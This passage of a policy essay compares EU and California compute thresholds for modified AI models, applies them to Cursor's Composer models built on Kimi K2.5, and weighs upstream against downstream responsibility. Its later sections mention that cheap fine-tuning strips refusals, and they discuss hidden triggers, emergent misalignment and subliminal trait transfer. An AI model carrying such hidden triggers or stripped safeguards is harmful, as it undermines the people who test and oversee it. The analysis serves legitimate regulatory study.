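California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. California therefore adds all of this compute together, whereas the EU compares the compute used for the modification with that used for the original model, and then considers the total separately.

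Before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model, a developer must publish a report on it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from developers above that revenue threshold.

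Because the total is cumulative, if a start-up briefly fine-tunes another company's released model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the resulting model also exceeds the 10²⁶ threshold. But the statute's definition of a frontier developer also refers to the computing power that this person has used or intends to use, which suggests that the start-up isn't covered. The wording is less clear for a company that adds a large share of the total without reaching 10²⁶ by itself.

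An earlier California bill, SB 1047, was closer to the EU's approach. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. Below either threshold, the original developer would have kept some responsibility for what others made from its model. This was one of the most disputed parts of the bill, because companies that publish weights can't control how others use them.

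### The tests applied to Composer

Cursor's Composer models show what these thresholds mean in practice. By Cursor's account, the base supplied about a quarter of Composer 2's compute and 15% of Composer 2.5's. Cursor's own training was therefore about 3 times the base's compute for Composer 2 (0.75 / 0.25) and 5.7 times for Composer 2.5 (0.85 / 0.15). With the earlier estimate of 6.0 × 10²⁴ operations for Kimi K2.5, the tests come out like this:

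| Test | Threshold | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, modifier becomes provider | 2.0 × 10²⁴ added | 1.8 × 10²⁵ added, 9 times the threshold | 3.4 × 10²⁵ added, 17 times the threshold |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ in total | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 4.0 × 10²⁵ |
| California, frontier model | 10²⁶ in total | 24% of the threshold | 40% of the threshold |

Both models are over the two European lines and under the Californian one. This is a calculation from public statements and not a finding about Cursor's legal position. It rests on four assumptions:

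- Kimi K2.5's training took about 6.0 × 10²⁴ operations, counting only the parameters that are active for each token.
- Cursor's percentages refer to total compute, and its figure for the base includes both the original K2 run and the training that turned K2 into K2.5.
- Cursor counted operations, not hours of chip time.
- Everything that Cursor counted is training compute in the legal sense.

The first assumption greatly affects the totals, but not the ratio between Cursor's training and the base's, which doesn't depend on the size of the base. The Commission's guidelines give the usual formula, 6 × parameters × tokens, for some dense models, in which every parameter is used for every token. Wrongly counting all of K2.5's parameters would give 1.9 × 10²⁶ for the base alone, which is above every threshold in the table.

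The last assumption is the most technical. For a model without systemic risk, the Commission counts only the compute that contributes directly to updating the weights. To decide whether a model has systemic risk, it uses a broader, cumulative figure:

| Included in the cumulative figure | Left out |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other updates to the weights | Training a reward model |
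| Generating private synthetic data, including samples that the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training that produced any weights the model started from | Training a teacher model used for distillation |
| | Evaluations, and experiments that only taught the researchers something |

Moonshot's training counts towards Composer's total because of the third entry on the left. The guidelines don't mention the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning. These look a lot like private synthetic data, so they presumably belong in the broader figure but might not belong in the narrower one.

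Almost no correction of this kind would change the result of the provider test. To bring Cursor's training compute below a third of the base model's, a correction would have to remove 89% of the compute that Cursor counted for Composer 2 and 94% for Composer 2.5.

The result of the 10²⁵ test is less certain. If Cursor counted chip time, and its chips did only a third as many operations per hour as Moonshot's because generating text uses chips inefficiently, Cursor's contribution to Composer 2 would fall to about 6 × 10²⁴ and the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵. The Commission accepts estimates within a margin of 30%, so this total would be too close to the threshold to tell whether Composer 2 exceeds it. Composer 2.5's total would still be about 1.7 × 10²⁵.

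Composer 2 would reach California's threshold only if K2.5's training had used more than four times as much compute as estimated, and Composer 2.5 only if it had used two and a half times as much. The much larger model that Cursor and SpaceX announced, at roughly 4 × 10²⁶ operations, would be well over the threshold.

Even if every number is right, crossing the thresholds doesn't settle the legal question, because a Composer model would also have to be general-purpose and on the EU market. Cursor might argue that a model built for software engineering is too narrow, though one that reads instructions, searches, plans and writes code does more than a model that only transcribes speech. Cursor could also argue, when notifying the Commission, that Composer lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act puts the burden of showing this on the provider.

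If the argument failed, Cursor would have to meet the safety duties even though its base model, K2.5, probably never triggered them, since K2.5 seems to have been trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Cursor would have to test for risks that might come from data only Moonshot has seen.

### What the licences ask for

Many open-weight models, including DeepSeek's R1, are released under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model as long as they keep the copyright notice. The licence also disclaims any warranty, so a downstream developer who finds a fault in the weights generally has no claim under the licence against whoever trained the model.

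Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires companies that distribute a product built on the model to display "Built with Llama" and follow Meta's acceptable use policy. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released also need separate permission from Meta.

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 under the MIT licence with one change. A commercial product that uses the model, or anything derived from it, must prominently display "Kimi K2.5" in its user interface if the product has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

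Cursor announced in November 2025 that it had passed $1 billion in annualised revenue, or about $83 million a month. The plain wording of the public licence would require an editor with that revenue to show the name if it ran a derivative of K2.5, and Composer 2 didn't show it at launch. But Moonshot congratulated Cursor instead of complaining, and said that Cursor was using the model through Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership. The terms of that partnership aren't public. If it came with its own licence terms, they may have replaced the public licence, including the display clause, but if it covered only hosting, the clause may still have applied.

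These licences rely on copyright, but it is also unsettled whether copyright protects a model's weights, which a computer calculated.

Under the AI Act, providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to write the technical documentation or the information for downstream companies, unless the model has systemic risk. The Commission says that a licence doesn't qualify for this exemption if, for example, it requires additional licensing above a certain number of users, as Llama's does. A licence that requires attribution can still qualify. Kimi's licence requires attribution only above a certain size, so it resembles both cases. It seems closer to an attribution requirement, since a large company can comply by displaying two words.

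Companies that build on open weights need to know what went into them, but the Act's exemption excuses many of the upstream developers who could tell them. Those developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Downstream developers may learn from the summary roughly where the text came from, but it is unlikely to show which model wrote the preference data, the detail that explained Olmo 3's sycophancy.

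### The case for upstream responsibility

The argument for holding the original developer responsible runs roughly like this:

1. Responsibility should fall on whoever can prevent a harm most effectively.
2. Some harms are only preventable in the first stages of training.
3. One upstream developer can protect thousands of derived models at once.
4. So the upstream developer should be responsible, including for models that others derive from its own.

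The evidence for the second premise is good. O'Brien and colleagues found that the effects of filtering pre-training data outlasted every post-training safeguard they compared it with, and a downstream developer can't filter data that somebody else has already trained on. The third premise follows from the number of derivatives, which exceeds 100,000 for Qwen alone.

The Commission objects that an upstream developer can't predict what a large modification will do, and that once the weights are public it may never see the result or be able to withdraw its model. This is convincing for particular changes but less so for the general pattern, because researchers have shown since 2023 that ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals. An upstream developer can be nearly certain that somebody will do this to its model, even if it doesn't know who. Before release, it could fine-tune the model on a few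 popular datasets and publish how much of its safety behaviour remains.

The conclusion also goes further than the premises. That only the developer can prevent some harms is a reason to hold it responsible for those harms, but not for an insecure-code dataset that another company chose. If a developer had to answer for everything that strangers do with its weights, its safest course would be to publish none, and outside researchers would lose the access that much of the evidence about these models depends on.

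### The case for downstream responsibility

The argument for holding the downstream developer responsible is that it makes the last changes, chooses the product and its users, and is the only party that can test the exact model people will use. Testing an earlier version isn't enough, because even a different random seed can change how often a fine-tuned model refuses requests.

The downstream developer also usually earns the money. Cursor sells subscriptions, while anyone can download K2.5 for free. It seems fair that whoever profits from a risk should pay to control it, but this only partly supports holding the downstream developer responsible. Upstream companies can also benefit commercially from giving weights away, by selling hosting or attracting customers, and Moonshot had a commercial arrangement covering Cursor's use. A hobbyist who uploads a fine-tuned model may earn nothing and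 still do harm.

The bigger difficulty is that a downstream developer may be unable to detect faults. It can easily run a refusal test, but hidden triggers and suppressed knowledge are much harder to find. Holding it responsible for such faults would punish it for something it had no way to discover. It could choose its suppliers carefully, as manufacturers do with parts, but only if suppliers disclose enough for it to compare them.

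Documentation duties will not stop a modifier who deliberately removes safeguards, so most of the practical protection against malicious use has to come from the upstream developer or whoever hosts the model.

### Dividing it

One compromise is to make each company answer for its own stage. The EU does this when it limits the documentation required of a company that modifies a model. This approach depends on tracing a harm to a stage, which is possible for some harms. If a model can explain how to make a pathogen, the knowledge came from its training data. Tests before and after fine-tuning will show whether a model stopped refusing harmful requests.

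But some failures depend on both stages. Emergent misalignment came from fine-tuning on a narrow dataset a model that already had some representation of a malicious assistant, and the same data had much less effect on weaker models. Subliminal learning is a bigger problem for the compromise. The numbers that carried a trait from one model to another showed no visible sign of it, and the trait usually passed only because both models had the same base. Two companies could each document their own stage honestly without either document showing the problem.

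A better division of responsibility would follow what each developer can do. The downstream developer can test the finished model, including the parts it didn't train, and decide whether to release it. The upstream developer can disclose what it filtered, which models generated its synthetic data and how well its safeguards hold up under fine-tuning. The EU has a version of the downstream duty for models with systemic risk. The open-source exemption does the most harm to upstream disclosure. Extending the disclosure duty to open-weight models would cost their developers little compared with training them, but it might deter a few small developers from publishing at all, which is the reason for the exemption.

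### Compute and cheap changes

These laws all assign duties based on compute, but in several cases from the previous sections, a tiny amount of compute greatly changed a model's behaviour.

Cao and colleagues weakened the refusals of many open models by fine-tuning them on 1,600 harmless examples, or 480,000 tokens if the examples averaged 300 tokens each. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning and pre-training use about the same compute per token, so someone modifying that model would need roughly 5 trillion tokens to exceed the EU's compute threshold, about ten million times as many as it takes to weaken the model's refusals.

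Fine-tuning can also change a model's capabilities with little compute. DeepSeek made its distilled 32-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning a Qwen model on 800,000 examples. Assuming 5,000 tokens per example and two passes, it used 8 billion tokens, or 0.04% of the 18 trillion that Alibaba reports for Qwen2.5, against a threshold of 33%. The distilled model was still far better at competition mathematics than a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained directly with reinforcement learning. Most of the compute behind its skill went into the teacher model, R1, and the Commission does not count a teacher's training.

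Successive modifications by different companies are another weak point. If three companies each added 30% of the original compute, one after another, the final model would have been trained with nearly twice the original compute. None of the three would have become a provider if the Commission compared each addition with the compute used for the first model.

Compute can mislead in the other direction as well, since a company might spend heavily on further training that changes very little.

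The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" and says that few modifications may currently meet the criterion. It defends the measure on practical grounds, because developers can calculate their compute before they start, whereas they discover a significant change in behaviour only afterwards and can dispute it. Regulators also couldn't evaluate each of the 100,000 models derived from Qwen. Newsom took the opposite view when he vetoed SB 1047, objecting that small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

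The one-third figure is only an indicator, though, and the underlying test is still whether the model has changed significantly. The Commission could therefore treat a modification that used little compute as creating a new provider, if it noticed the modification. It would be more likely to notice if a small addition to the rule required anyone who distributes a modified model to run the same short set of safety tests on the original and modified versions and publish both results. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, this would take a few hours on one machine. The tests would detect lost refusals, which are by far the best-documented damage and which a compute threshold misses completely, but they wouldn't detect a hidden trigger or a subtle shift in values.
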